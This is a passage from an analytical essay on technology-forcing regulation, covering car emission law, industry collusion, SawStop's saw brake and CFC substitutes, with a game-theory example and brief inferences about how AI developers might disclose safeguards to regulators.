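Their certificates also soon became much less useful. By September 1965 the legislature had ruled out compulsory maintenance. The Board doubted that the devices would still meet the limits after a year's normal driving without it, so requiring certified devices did not guarantee cleaner cars on the road. Until the state required regular servicing, the Board restricted the certificates of devices that were not in production. It also limited Chrysler's certificate to the 1966 model year, and its chairman said that California needed tougher tests so that controls would keep working with the maintenance most owners gave their cars.

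Used cars might have offered the outside firms another market. At a legislative hearing in March 1966, Louis Fuller, the air pollution control officer for Los Angeles County, said that the approved device for used cars cost around $85 to $90, above the legal ceiling of $65. Norris-Thermador, a partner in one of the certified converters, might have been able to sell a device for $65, but according to Fuller, it was reluctant to invest millions of dollars while the law required two approved devices and nobody knew what the legislature would do next.

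Miller and Solomon write that many independent developers left the field because they found California's process too unreliable to justify the investment. This was a serious weakness in the technology-following approach, which needed outsiders to offer new equipment for each new round of limits. The only customers for equipment on new cars were the carmakers, who had just shown that they would use their own systems. The speed of the August announcement also raised suspicions of collusion, which led to a federal antitrust case in 1969.

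### Congress sets the limits first

Federal officials were losing patience with this approach too. In 1967 John Gardner, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, told a Senate committee that the state of the art had "tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, the leading advocate of the 1970 law, argued that Congress should first establish what public health required, even if that meant asking industry to do what seemed impossible.

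The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the level allowed in 1970. They also required a 90 percent cut in nitrogen oxides in 1976, measured from the average 1971 car. Equitable Growth (2016) notes that these performance standards did not specify what the new control devices might be. Tom Cackette, a former California regulator, told Hagerty that power plant owners could install equipment that already existed, while carmakers had to invent whatever they lacked.

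Ford told Congress in 1970 that it could not keep producing cars after 1 January 1975 with existing technology, according to Resilience. The company was right that the technology was not ready. In July 1971 EPA reported to Congress that nobody had yet identified the final control system for 1975 or the technology for 1976. It passed on informal industry estimates that meeting the 1975 limits would cost $80 to $600 per car. EPA nevertheless described itself as "moderately optimistic" about 1975, especially because it expected unleaded petrol to be generally available by then. Lead ruins catalysts, so the carmakers' success depended partly on what the oil companies sold.

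EPA also noted that carmakers had significantly increased their research since the Act passed. At its hearings in May 1971, public interest groups answered the industry's doubts by pointing to earlier deadlines that companies had resisted and then met.

If nobody had produced a working system, California would have had no rule, but under the federal Act carmakers could not have legally sold new cars.

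### Who had to prove what

Congress left the carmakers one way to get more time. EPA's Administrator could suspend the 1975 limits for a single year, but only on finding that:

1. the delay was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
2. the company had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
3. the company had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
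4. neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that the technology was available.

The third condition placed the burden of proof on the carmaker. Volvo applied first, in March 1972, and Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and the truck maker International Harvester soon followed. After three weeks of hearings, EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus rejected all five applications in May. The four American companies went to court, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to EPA in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*.

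The main issue in the case was how far EPA could rely on prediction. The Academy's committee had reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was not available at that time, and hardly any of the companies' test cars had met the limits. EPA had adjusted the test results for improvements it expected by 1975, such as cleaner fuel, and calculated that production cars would comply. The judges held that the companies' tests on actual vehicles were enough to require EPA to show that its method of prediction was reliable, and that EPA had not done so.

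The court ruled this way because it thought wrongly refusing a delay would be worse than wrongly granting one. An unneeded delay would make new cars dirtier for a year, but the court feared that refusing a needed one would have "grave economic consequences", including lost jobs. The judges also doubted that any Administrator would shut down the car industry in 1975. They expected EPA to relax the limits at the last minute if a major company could not comply. That would penalise the company that had prepared best, which at the time seemed to be Ford.

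The ruling brought the federal regime closer to California's than the text of the Act implied. A company asking for a delay still had to prove that the technology was unavailable, but it could do so with failed tests. EPA could answer with cars that had passed or with a forecast it could defend as reliable, but cars that had passed were much safer evidence in court.

### The 1973 suspension

EPA held more than two weeks of new hearings in March 1973. It gathered evidence from carmakers, oil companies, public interest groups and catalyst makers, partly by subpoena. Ruckelshaus's decision of 11 April, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), describes their positions. Every carmaker argued that catalysts could not yet achieve the required emission cuts. They also expected production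 stoppages in the first year, even if their prototypes passed. Chrysler thought a large share of the converters would fail after sale and expose it to recalls and warranty claims. Ford and General Motors were less pessimistic and proposed limits for California that would require catalysts on all the cars they sold there.

Two Japanese companies had already found ways to do without a catalyst. Honda's engine ignited a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture in a separate chamber, and the flame then spread to a much leaner mixture in the cylinder, which had enough oxygen to burn the fuel more completely. Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, used a rotary engine. Ruckelshaus accepted that some alternative engines could achieve the Act's reductions, but nobody at the hearings seriously argued that the industry could meet basic demand for new cars in 1975 without conventional engines in roughly their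 current numbers. Honda had shown that a car could meet the limits, but not that Detroit could replace its engine plants in two years.

Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension but set interim limits strict enough to require catalysts on all passenger cars sold in California, about a tenth of the national market, and on some cars elsewhere. He could instead have required catalysts on every conventional 1975 car, or set interim limits that engine adjustments alone could meet.

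| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limits, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California limits, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The national interim limits cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by about 83 percent from the levels of a car without controls, and the California limits cut them by about 90 percent. The original limits would have cut them by 95 to 96 percent. Congress's figure for the original limits was lower, at 90 percent, because Congress measured from the 1970 level, which already reflected some controls.

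Ruckelshaus allowed the delay mainly because he worried that if companies put converters on their whole range at once, parts shortages, inaccurate machining and faulty assembly could cause serious economic disruption. A year of limited production would let companies learn, hold Ford and General Motors to their commitment to equip every California model, and give the Japanese engines an early trial on the market.

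The evidence on catalysts did not prevent the delay, but without it Ruckelshaus would have had little basis for interim limits that required catalysts anywhere. As in 1964, firms outside the car industry had developed much of the technology. Resilience names Corning and Engelhard among the companies that worked on it with the carmakers. Unlike the developers of 1964, these suppliers had customers with a legal deadline.

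### When cars met the limits

Most new American cars in the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. Even the weakened national limits roughly halved the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide that a new car could emit, compared with 1974.

The original limits took much longer. Congress and EPA postponed them several more times, partly because of the oil crisis that began in late 1973 and partly because of concern that catalysts could release sulphuric acid. New cars had to meet the hydrocarbon limit in 1980, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, six years late, with temporary waivers for some models. Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile for 1981, and carmakers did not have to meet the original figure nationwide until the mid-1990s.

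The eventual solution was the three-way catalyst, which removes nitrogen oxides as well as hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. It removes all three only if the engine burns fuel and air in almost exactly the right proportion, so cars with this system have a sensor that measures oxygen in the exhaust and a controller that keeps correcting the fuel supply. Volvo, which had been the first company to ask for a delay in 1972, was the first to sell the system, on California cars of the 1977 model year.

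A report published by the California Air Resources Board examined the two sharpest rounds of tightening, in 1975 and from 1979 to 1981, and found that emission rules had only a minor effect on total sales of new cars. It also cited an analysis of several decades of car prices that detected no effect from emission or safety rules. Although Ford did continue making cars after 1 January 1975, the agency had a motive to emphasise cases in which earlier warnings had proved exaggerated, because the report assessed new limits on greenhouse gases that carmakers opposed on grounds of cost.

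The missed deadlines are evidence that the 1970 Act was a poor forecast of what industry could do. They are weaker evidence that it failed to speed up development, because the Act kept companies working on a problem that California's law had let them leave to others. We cannot know how quickly catalysts would have spread without the Act. Carmakers might have introduced some controls anyway, but it seems less likely that they would have put converters on most of their cars within five years.

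### Honda's 1995 engine and the zero-emission quota

In 1990 California adopted another technology-forcing programme. It set a strict limit for "ultra-low-emission" vehicles and a sales quota for zero-emission vehicles, which in practice meant battery-electric cars. Under the original plan, the quota would rise to 10 percent of sales.

American carmakers said the ultra-low limit was unrealistically expensive to meet. In January 1995 Honda announced that it could build a petrol engine that met the limit at a reasonable cost. A Ford spokesperson quoted by Miller and Solomon responded that probably all manufacturers had some vehicles at that level and chose not to announce them until they had cleared all the hurdles. Honda said the tone had changed from "This can't be done" to "anybody can do that".

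The limit was already more than four years old when Honda made its announcement. But once a competitor said it could comply at a reasonable price, other carmakers could no longer argue convincingly that the limit was out of reach. Honda's rivals may already have been developing similar engines, in which case the announcement revealed existing knowledge as much as it added any. California might also have kept the limit without Honda.

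The zero-emission quota fared worse, though it too followed a demonstration. General Motors had shown a prototype electric car, the Impact, in Los Angeles in January 1990, several months before the state adopted the quota. The prototype performed well on the road but left open what a production version would cost and whether its batteries would last. No large carmaker demonstrated that it could meet the quota the way Honda had for the ultra-low limit. In 1996, after an expert panel advised that suitable batteries would not be ready in time, the state dropped the quotas for the first few years. It later revised the rest several times.

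Miller and Solomon credit the quota with rapid advances in electric vehicles and reject the idea that it simply failed. They say it also helped bring hybrid cars to market sooner, because hybrids could use the improved batteries and other components. The quota may have helped the technology in these ways, but it still lost much of its force as a rule. EPA meanwhile moved back towards technology-following. In 1995 it proposed a programme for other states that made sales of zero-emission vehicles voluntary and called for criteria describing what a retail market for them would need.

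### What a demonstration did under each regime

In California, a demonstration triggered the rule despite incomplete evidence on durability and cost, because the legislature had decided in advance that two certificates would be enough. Few inventors can count on a law like that. Without one, someone has to persuade a regulator to start writing a rule, and a carmaker can respond by raising doubts about durability and cost, which the Board's staff had left open.

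Under the 1970 Act the rule came first, and a demonstration then helped defend it against delay. That defence had to meet a stricter test than California's certificates did, because after *International Harvester* EPA had to consider whether the whole industry could build enough complying cars. Catalysts and Honda's engine did not meet that test in 1973, but the catalyst evidence still secured stricter interim limits than carmakers could have met by adjusting their engines. By 1995 Honda only had to answer the claim that the ultra-low limit was too expensive, which it could do with a single engine and a price.

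## Why companies hide or promote a working alternative

Honda announced its clean petrol engine in 1995. If Ford's spokesperson was right, other carmakers had similar vehicles and kept quiet about them. Either choice can be profitable. A company that shows it can meet a stricter limit may then be held to it, which economists call the ratchet effect because the regulator tightens the standard each time a company shows progress. But the stricter limit may also apply to competitors who will struggle to comply, an effect known as raising rivals' costs.

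In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) put both incentives into one model to find out when each is stronger.

### The model's four periods

1. The regulator announces a future performance standard that applies equally to every company. At this point compliance may cost more than it is worth to society.
2. Each company decides how much to spend on research that would make compliance cheaper.
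3. The regulator looks at the results and can tighten or relax the standard.
4. The companies compete for customers under the final standard.

Research can change the rule only because the regulator can revise it in period 3. Few regulators can bind themselves or their successors, so in period 2 each company has to consider how its results will affect the final standard. Research lowers the company's own compliance costs, and it raises its rivals' costs if the regulator responds with a stricter standard. But the company must pay for the research and meet the stricter standard itself, and some of its knowledge may leak to competitors.

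Puller solved the model numerically for one set of assumptions. If the regulator could revise the standard later, a monopolist did no research, and the regulator required a 77% cut in pollution per unit, compared with 90% when it could commit in advance. With two equal companies, the cut was 97% or 98% whether or not the regulator could commit. Neither company could safely stop its research, because the other might pull ahead and benefit from a stricter standard. But when 80% or more of the technology leaked to the competitor, both stopped innovating. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the assumptions.

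The regulator in this model sees everything the companies achieve, so a company can avoid a stricter rule only by not doing the research. Real companies can also do the research and hide it. Others promote what they find. The economist Thomas Lyon, writing in the magazine Regulation (2003), considers regulators who are unsure how much it costs to cut pollution. A company that cuts its own voluntarily gives them evidence that others could do so at modest expense, and politicians may trust this evidence more than lobbying. DuPont did this with substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Lyon contrasts such cases with industry-wide voluntary programmes, which usually aim to convince politicians that no rule is needed.

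### A worked example

Puller gives a formula for two companies that sell the same product and each choose how much to make. The market price is *a* minus *b* times their total output. If company *i* has a cost of *c_i* per unit and its rival has a cost of *c_j*, company *i* earns:

profit = (a − 2c_i + c_j)² ÷ 9b

Let *a* be 100, *b* be 1 and each company's cost be 40. Without a rule, each earns 60² ÷ 9 = 400.

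Now suppose one company has found a cheap method, so a rule would cost it 2 per unit and its rival 10. The innovator would earn (100 − 84 + 50)² ÷ 9 = 484, and the rival (100 − 100 + 42)² ÷ 9 = 196. The innovator gains because the market price rises from 60 to 64, which more than covers its extra cost, and because it takes some of its rival's sales.

If the rival can copy the method freely, both pay 2 and each earns about 374, which is less than they earned without the rule. A monopolist has no rival to disadvantage, so its profit, (a − c)² ÷ 4b, falls from 900 to 841.

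| Situation | Innovator | Rival | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 400 | 400 | 900 |
| Rule, and only the innovator has the cheap method | 484 | 196 | – |
| Rule, and everyone has the cheap method | 374 | 374 | 841 |
| Rule, and nobody has the cheap method | 278 | 278 | 625 |

If the regulator will act only once someone demonstrates a method, companies will compare their position under the rule with the first row. The innovator should publish only if rivals can't copy the method and the rule would give it a fairly large cost advantage, and should otherwise stay quiet. In this formula, if there is one rival, the rule must add more than twice as much to the rival's cost as to the innovator's. With three equally placed rivals, about one and a third times as much is enough.

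If the rule is coming anyway, the last row is the right comparison, and every company is better off with the cheap method. Even the monopolist earns 841 instead of 625, and two companies that share the method earn 374 each instead of 278. Companies therefore have good reason to demonstrate an easily copied method after a legislature has set a firm date, but little reason to do so before. Under California's two-device law, the demonstrations had to come first, which helps explain why they came from companies that did not make cars.

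The example leaves out the cost of research and treats the standard as fixed. In Puller's more complete model, a company with a moderate cost advantage sometimes did more research when the regulator could still revise the standard, because each advance led the regulator to set a standard that was harder for its rival to meet.

### Carmakers that agreed not to compete

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. According to the Pop History Dig, a history website with little sympathy for the carmakers, the department said the companies had agreed to introduce new controls only together, install them only on an agreed date, and buy up patents from outside inventors. The companies replied that they had pooled their research and shared licences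 to solve a public health problem faster.

Both sides could have been describing the same arrangement, because sharing every advance spreads good methods quickly but also denies a company that makes a breakthrough any lead over its competitors. In the worked example, that company would earn 374 instead of 484 and would have been better off with no rule. S. Smith Griswold, the head of air pollution control in Los Angeles County, made much the same argument in 1964, when he said the agreement seemed to guarantee that no manufacturer would "break ranks". When Ford publicised an early catalytic device in 1957, the other companies rebuked it.

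Puller does not think joint research has to work this way. If members also run their own research programmes, each still has to worry that another will get ahead.

The case never went to trial. After an 18-month grand jury investigation, a department memorandum recommended criminal charges, but the department brought a civil suit instead. It settled that September through a consent decree, which a judge approved in October. The decree barred the companies from conspiring to hold back controls. For ten years it also barred them from making joint statements to regulators about emission standards, so each had to say separately what it could achieve. The companies admitted nothing, and the grand jury's evidence stayed sealed.

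Congressman Phillip Burton published the memorandum in 1971. It was the prosecutors' summary of their own case, so it shows what they thought they could prove rather than what a court would have found. Twenty-eight states and ten cities and counties also sued. In 1973 a judge dismissed 34 of the 38 cases, ruling that antitrust law did not give him the power to make carmakers solve the smog problem.

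The evidence of collusion is firmer in a later European case, because the companies admitted it. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had illegally limited competition over cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies coordinated the size of the tanks, the distance between refills and the average amount of AdBlue a car would use. Each company could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust much more thoroughly than the law required.

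The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission objected that the companies had the technology to do better than the emission limits required and had agreed not to compete on it. It did not say that the agreement had produced cars that broke the limits. An agreement like this makes it harder for regulators to learn what a stricter limit would cost, since no company sells a car that would meet it.

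### Companies that wanted a stricter rule

Other companies with a technical lead have asked for regulation. In Puller's account, the appliance maker Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger US efficiency standards, and an executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive advantage.

In June 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulators research suggesting that refiners could make cleaner petrol relatively cheaply, but did not tell them that it had applied for a patent six months earlier. That November the regulators adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent application, and in 1992 Unocal amended the application to match the standard more closely. It announced its patent in January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect, and courts later awarded it 5.75 cents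 a gallon from refiners that infringed. The Federal Trade Commission accused Unocal of deception in 2003. Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the patents in 2005, when Chevron bought the company.

As far as the published facts go, Unocal's research was sound. But the regulators relied on it to estimate what compliance would cost, and their estimate did not include a royalty.

### SawStop's brake

The dispute over SawStop's table saws lasted more than twenty years and is unusually well documented. A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. According to *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, in 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, wondered whether a saw could stop its blade quickly enough to protect a finger. His design puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity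 much better than dry wood, so the signal changes when a finger touches the blade, and the saw fires a brake into the teeth. The blade stops within milliseconds, and its momentum carries it below the table. Gass demonstrated the device by pushing hot dogs into a running saw.

In April 2003, Gass and others connected with the company SawStop petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require this kind of protection on all table saws. Saws with the brake went on sale in 2004. The CPSC formally began work on a rule in 2011, proposed one in 2017 and published a revised proposal in November 2023.

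CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) sets out a performance standard under which a saw may cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that stands in for a finger and moves towards the blade at one metre per second. This limit is based on research by the testing organisation UL, which found that cuts deeper than 4 millimetres tend to need complicated treatment. CPSC subtracted half a millimetre because the probe has no outer layer of skin. In its tests, a SawStop saw cut the probe to a depth of 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres, and a Bosch saw with a different mechanism cut it to a depth of 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres.

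### Injuries, prices and blade guards

CPSC estimated that table saw blades caused about 49,000 medically treated injuries in 2017. Roughly 4,500 were amputations, which accounted for more than half of the $3.97 billion total cost. That total includes medical care and lost work, but 69% of it is a dollar value assigned to pain and suffering.

Portable bench saws make up most of the market, and CPSC expected the rule to raise their prices by $285 to $700. The cheapest models, which sold for under $150, would cost at least $400. Sales of all table saws would fall by 17% to 50%. CPSC still estimated the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

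Those figures are somewhat too high because CPSC assumed that the technology would prevent 90% of injury costs, but calculated the final benefit as if it would prevent all of them. Using 90% gives a net benefit of roughly $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, which is still large.

The agency had more trouble with the possibility that better blade guards were already solving the problem. A voluntary industry standard had required them on new saws since 2010, and by law CPSC may not issue a rule if such a standard deals adequately with the risk and companies follow it. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk was about seven times higher on saws without the newer guards. This suggested that the guards worked well and that injuries might fall as people replaced old saws. But emergency departments treated about 30,000 of these injuries in both 2010 and 2021, although many more saws had the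 new guards by 2021. CPSC gave more weight to this trend because the study covered only one year and cautious people might be more likely to own newer saws. It conceded that the net benefit of a rule might be slightly negative if the guards were as effective as the study suggested.

The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the trade group for SawStop's competitors, argues that voluntary standards are working and that the rule would more than double the cost of table saws. UL tried to add a limit on the depth of cut to the voluntary standard, but the proposals failed in ballots in 2015 and 2016.

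### The patents

CPSC's proposal let companies choose the method, but patents limited their options. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission about Bosch's saw in 2015, and in January 2017 the trade commission barred Bosch from importing or selling it. Four months later, CPSC published its first proposal, which used the Bosch saw as one of its two examples of working technology.

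Most of the opposition then focused on who would control the technology. When the commissioners voted 3–1 to publish the revised proposal in October 2023, Peter Feldman cast the only vote against. In a statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), he objected that the petitioner held more than 100 related patents and that CPSC did not know whether other companies could license them or at what price. CPSC acknowledged that it could not estimate the royalties, and it had no legal power to make SawStop grant licences. CPSC pointed to a third design, from the Austrian company Felder, as a sign that competitors would find alternatives.

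In the worked example, a rival whose own method costs 10 per unit would pay up to 8 per unit for a licence to use one that costs 2. If the innovator charged the full 8, it would earn 596, including the fees, and the rival would still earn only 196. A patent holder would therefore usually rather sell an expensive licence than refuse one. CPSC left royalties out of its cost-benefit calculation because they transfer money between parties, but other manufacturers and their customers would still have had to pay them.

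In February 2024, SawStop tried to answer the objection by promising to give up US patent 9,724,840 on the day the proposed safety rule took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule* reports that its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had identified this patent as their key obstacle.

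The offer makes more sense given that SawStop already fitted the brake to every saw it sold. In the example, a company that pays 2 per unit for safety while its rival pays nothing earns 348, and the rival earns 427. A rule that made both pay 2 would raise the safer company's profit to 374, even if that company gave the method away without royalties. The example overstates SawStop's handicap, since some customers will pay more for a safer saw, but it shows why a company in that position might want a rule.

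In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder over three other patents. In response, *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) called SawStop "very much a gatekeeper" and said it had offered only one patent out of more than 100. The lawsuit badly damaged SawStop's case, because Felder's saw had been CPSC's best evidence that companies could comply without SawStop's permission.

### The withdrawal

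Feldman became acting chairman in 2025. On 20 August, CPSC (2025) announced that it would withdraw the proposal and several others, and Feldman said the agency would not pursue rules that gave "unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". A German company, TTS, had owned SawStop since 2017. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'* reports that the Federal Trade Commission had also recommended dropping the rule, which angered the National Consumers League. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) made the withdrawal formal on 29 September. To regulate blade injuries in future, CPSC will have to publish a new proposal.

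Premise 2 was that a demonstration removes doubt about feasibility, and SawStop's removed most of the doubt about whether a saw could protect a finger. By 2023 the company had reported more than 7,000 activations of its brake without a severe injury, and CPSC had confirmed that the technology also worked on a compact saw. The demonstration did much less to settle whether the brake would make the cheapest saws too expensive, and it could not show what SawStop would charge for a licence.

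Premise 3, that lawmakers respond with a specific rule, held only partly. CPSC did draft a precise, measurable requirement, which it could hardly have done without a working device. But the agency took eight years to start and another twelve to reach the revised proposal. Its leadership then changed before it could finish. Commissioner Richard Trumka, who voted for the proposal in 2023, complained that the agency had wasted 20 years.

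Trumka suggested that manufacturers avoided selling safer saws because injured users of their older models might then sue. They had some reason to worry, because in 2011 a federal appeals court upheld a $1.5 million jury award to Carlos Osorio, who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw and argued that its design was defective because it lacked technology like SawStop's. SawStop's technology thus made the vague duty to design a reasonably safe product more demanding without any new rule. But a jury's verdict binds only the parties to the case, and most saws still went on sale without a brake.

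### What this suggests about AI developers

The predictions here are inferences from Puller's model and from other industries. They are not findings about AI companies.

A developer would probably be most willing to publicise a safeguard that is cheap for it and hard for others to copy, perhaps because the safeguard depends on the developer's own software or on data only it has. The developer would then have a reason to publish the results and the cost but keep the details secret. Regulators would face something like the SawStop problem, because they would have good evidence that one company can comply and little evidence about the rest. They could reasonably ask for the licence terms, or for a test on another company's model, before writing the rule.

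If a safeguard is easy to copy, developers have less to gain from showing that it works cheaply, unless a rule is already coming or they are already paying for the safeguard themselves. Universities, government institutes and charities do not lose profits when a rule gets stricter, so they may be better placed to run these demonstrations. Puller makes a similar case for publicly funded research where a monopolist would otherwise hold back.

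Whether a company supports a rule should also depend on which competitors the rule covers. In the example, a rule that costs a developer 2 per unit but doesn't apply to its competitor reduces the developer's profit from 400 to 348. Even a company with an excellent safeguard might therefore oppose a national rule that left out foreign developers, but support the same rule if it covered everyone selling in that market.

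Agreements between developers to share safety research could spread good methods, but they could also remove the reward for developing one first, as the carmakers' agreement did. One precaution would be to let each company report its results and costs to regulators separately.

AI companies also publish research to attract staff, reassure customers and improve their reputations, none of which appears in the formula. Researchers could test the model by comparing what developers disclose about different safeguards. If the model is right, developers should report costs more readily for safeguards that competitors would find hard to copy.

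## Whether substitutes for CFCs led to the ozone treaty or followed from it

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used to cool refrigerators, blow foam, clean circuit boards and propel sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed richer countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. Production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade.

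Few people dispute that the treaty worked, but there is disagreement about what made it possible. If good substitutes already existed, the treaty is a clear case of premise 3, that lawmakers respond to a demonstration with a specific rule. If companies developed the substitutes because of the treaty, the treaty looks more like the technology-forcing car law of 1970.

### Two accounts of the treaty

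The common account is that agreement was easy because substitutes were ready. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), attributes the treaty's success largely to American self-interest. The US government expected benefits so much larger than the costs that the cuts would have been worth making even if no other country had joined. He adds that American companies led the development of substitutes and had begun moving to safe alternatives before the treaty.

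Economic theory supports the same conclusion. In a model Scott Barrett published in 1994, each country pays for its own pollution cuts but all countries share the benefits, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Large agreements last only when cuts are cheap, and countries would then have made most of those cuts anyway.

Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, gave the opposite account, writing that the treaty was "moving industry in directions that two years earlier had been considered impossible". The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, points out that Benedick supported this claim only with press articles. Benedick also recalled that the outcome of the talks was uncertain until the last minute. Two events that helped the treaty had little to do with the state of research on substitutes. President Reagan unexpectedly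 overruled members of the administration to approve the treaty, and Britain, the main European opponent, gave up the presidency of the European Community, which left countries that favoured controls to lead for Europe.

### What DuPont knew and what it wanted

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, with more than half of US capacity in the mid-1970s. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) drew on interviews with company officials to explain why DuPont went from opposing CFC regulation to supporting it.

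By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs, most of them from two families of similar chemicals. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen and less chlorine, so they do much less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. Chemists had known many of these molecules since the 1930s, but the candidates were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. In the early 1980s the scientific warnings became milder and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, so DuPont stopped funding the research.

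In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. In a September 1986 position statement, DuPont said it would support an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate danger at current levels, but thought nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It also said companies could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years if they had the necessary incentives, which neither the market nor regulators had yet provided. Companies would need that time to test the alternatives for toxicity, build factories and change the equipment that used CFCs.

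The statement was a conditional forecast by a well-informed company. DuPont had evidence that some replacements would work technically, but it had not shown that it could make them at scale or that anyone would pay for them.

DuPont had strong commercial reasons to want regulation. When the US banned most CFC sprays in 1978, European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays at home, and American companies lost an estimated 20% of the world market. The ban also left American companies with spare capacity, so CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for a decade. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the new chemicals to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, with better margins and fewer competitors. Refrigerator makers could tolerate the higher price because coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But nobody would buy the new chemicals while cheaper CFCs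 remained legal, so DuPont needed a rule, preferably one that also bound its European rivals and raised their costs.

Some people have suspected that DuPont wanted a ban because its old CFC patents were expiring. Company officials denied that this influenced them. DuPont also did not have many patents on replacements in 1987. Dugoua's count shows that it applied for most of its patents on CFC substitutes after 1989.

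DuPont publicly favoured a limit on CFC production rather than a cut, and wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition when the EPA was proposing 10. It accepted the treaty's 50% cut partly because it feared a stricter American law. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

### Counting patents before and after 1987

Dugoua tested whether work on substitutes came before or after the treaty. The study covers 14 molecules. A technical report in December 1988 had examined 12 of them as possible replacements, and the other two come from histories of the treaty. Dugoua searched the text of US patents and of about 1.8 million scientific articles for every name these molecules go by, including 39 alternative names for HCFC-22 alone.

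A simple count before and after 1987 could mislead, because chemical research might have been growing anyway. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. From these, Dugoua chose the 28 whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from the other:

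effect = (change in mentions of CFC substitutes) − (change in mentions of the comparison chemicals)

Dugoua also compared the 14 substitutes, as a group, with a "synthetic control", a mix of pollutants weighted to match the substitutes' history before the treaty as closely as possible.

| | Patents, 1988–1992 | Articles, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per substitute per year before the treaty | 5.4 | 2.2 |
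| Extra per substitute per year (difference-in-differences) | about 21 | about 13 |
| Increase by that method | about 400% | 500% to 580% |
| Extra per year for the whole group (synthetic control) | 84 | 49 |
| Increase by that method | about 135% | about 180% |

The two methods give such different results partly because the first counts a patent several times if it mentions several substitutes, so the 3,270 patents in the data become 5,999 mentions. The synthetic control counts each patent once, so its estimates are safer to quote. Even these imply that patenting more than doubled.

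The European producers' suspicion suggests another explanation, that companies may have invented the substitutes earlier, kept them secret and patented them only once a market was certain. If so, they would have rushed to file in the months after September 1987, before a competitor could patent the same thing. Dugoua's monthly counts show no such rush, only a gradual rise that became statistically clear in 1989. Secrecy would also have been difficult, because producers had to test new chemicals with the customers who would use them. Of the 566 companies that patented on substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before.

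In the weeks after the signing, DuPont and its competitor Allied each applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they had probably done some useful work before the treaty. But most of their patenting came later.

### What the comparison leaves open

Research on hazardous air pollutants can show trends in chemical research generally, but not how other news about ozone affected research on CFC substitutes. In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and gave strong evidence that chlorine compounds caused the Antarctic hole. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Companies might have stepped up their research on substitutes after that report even without a treaty.

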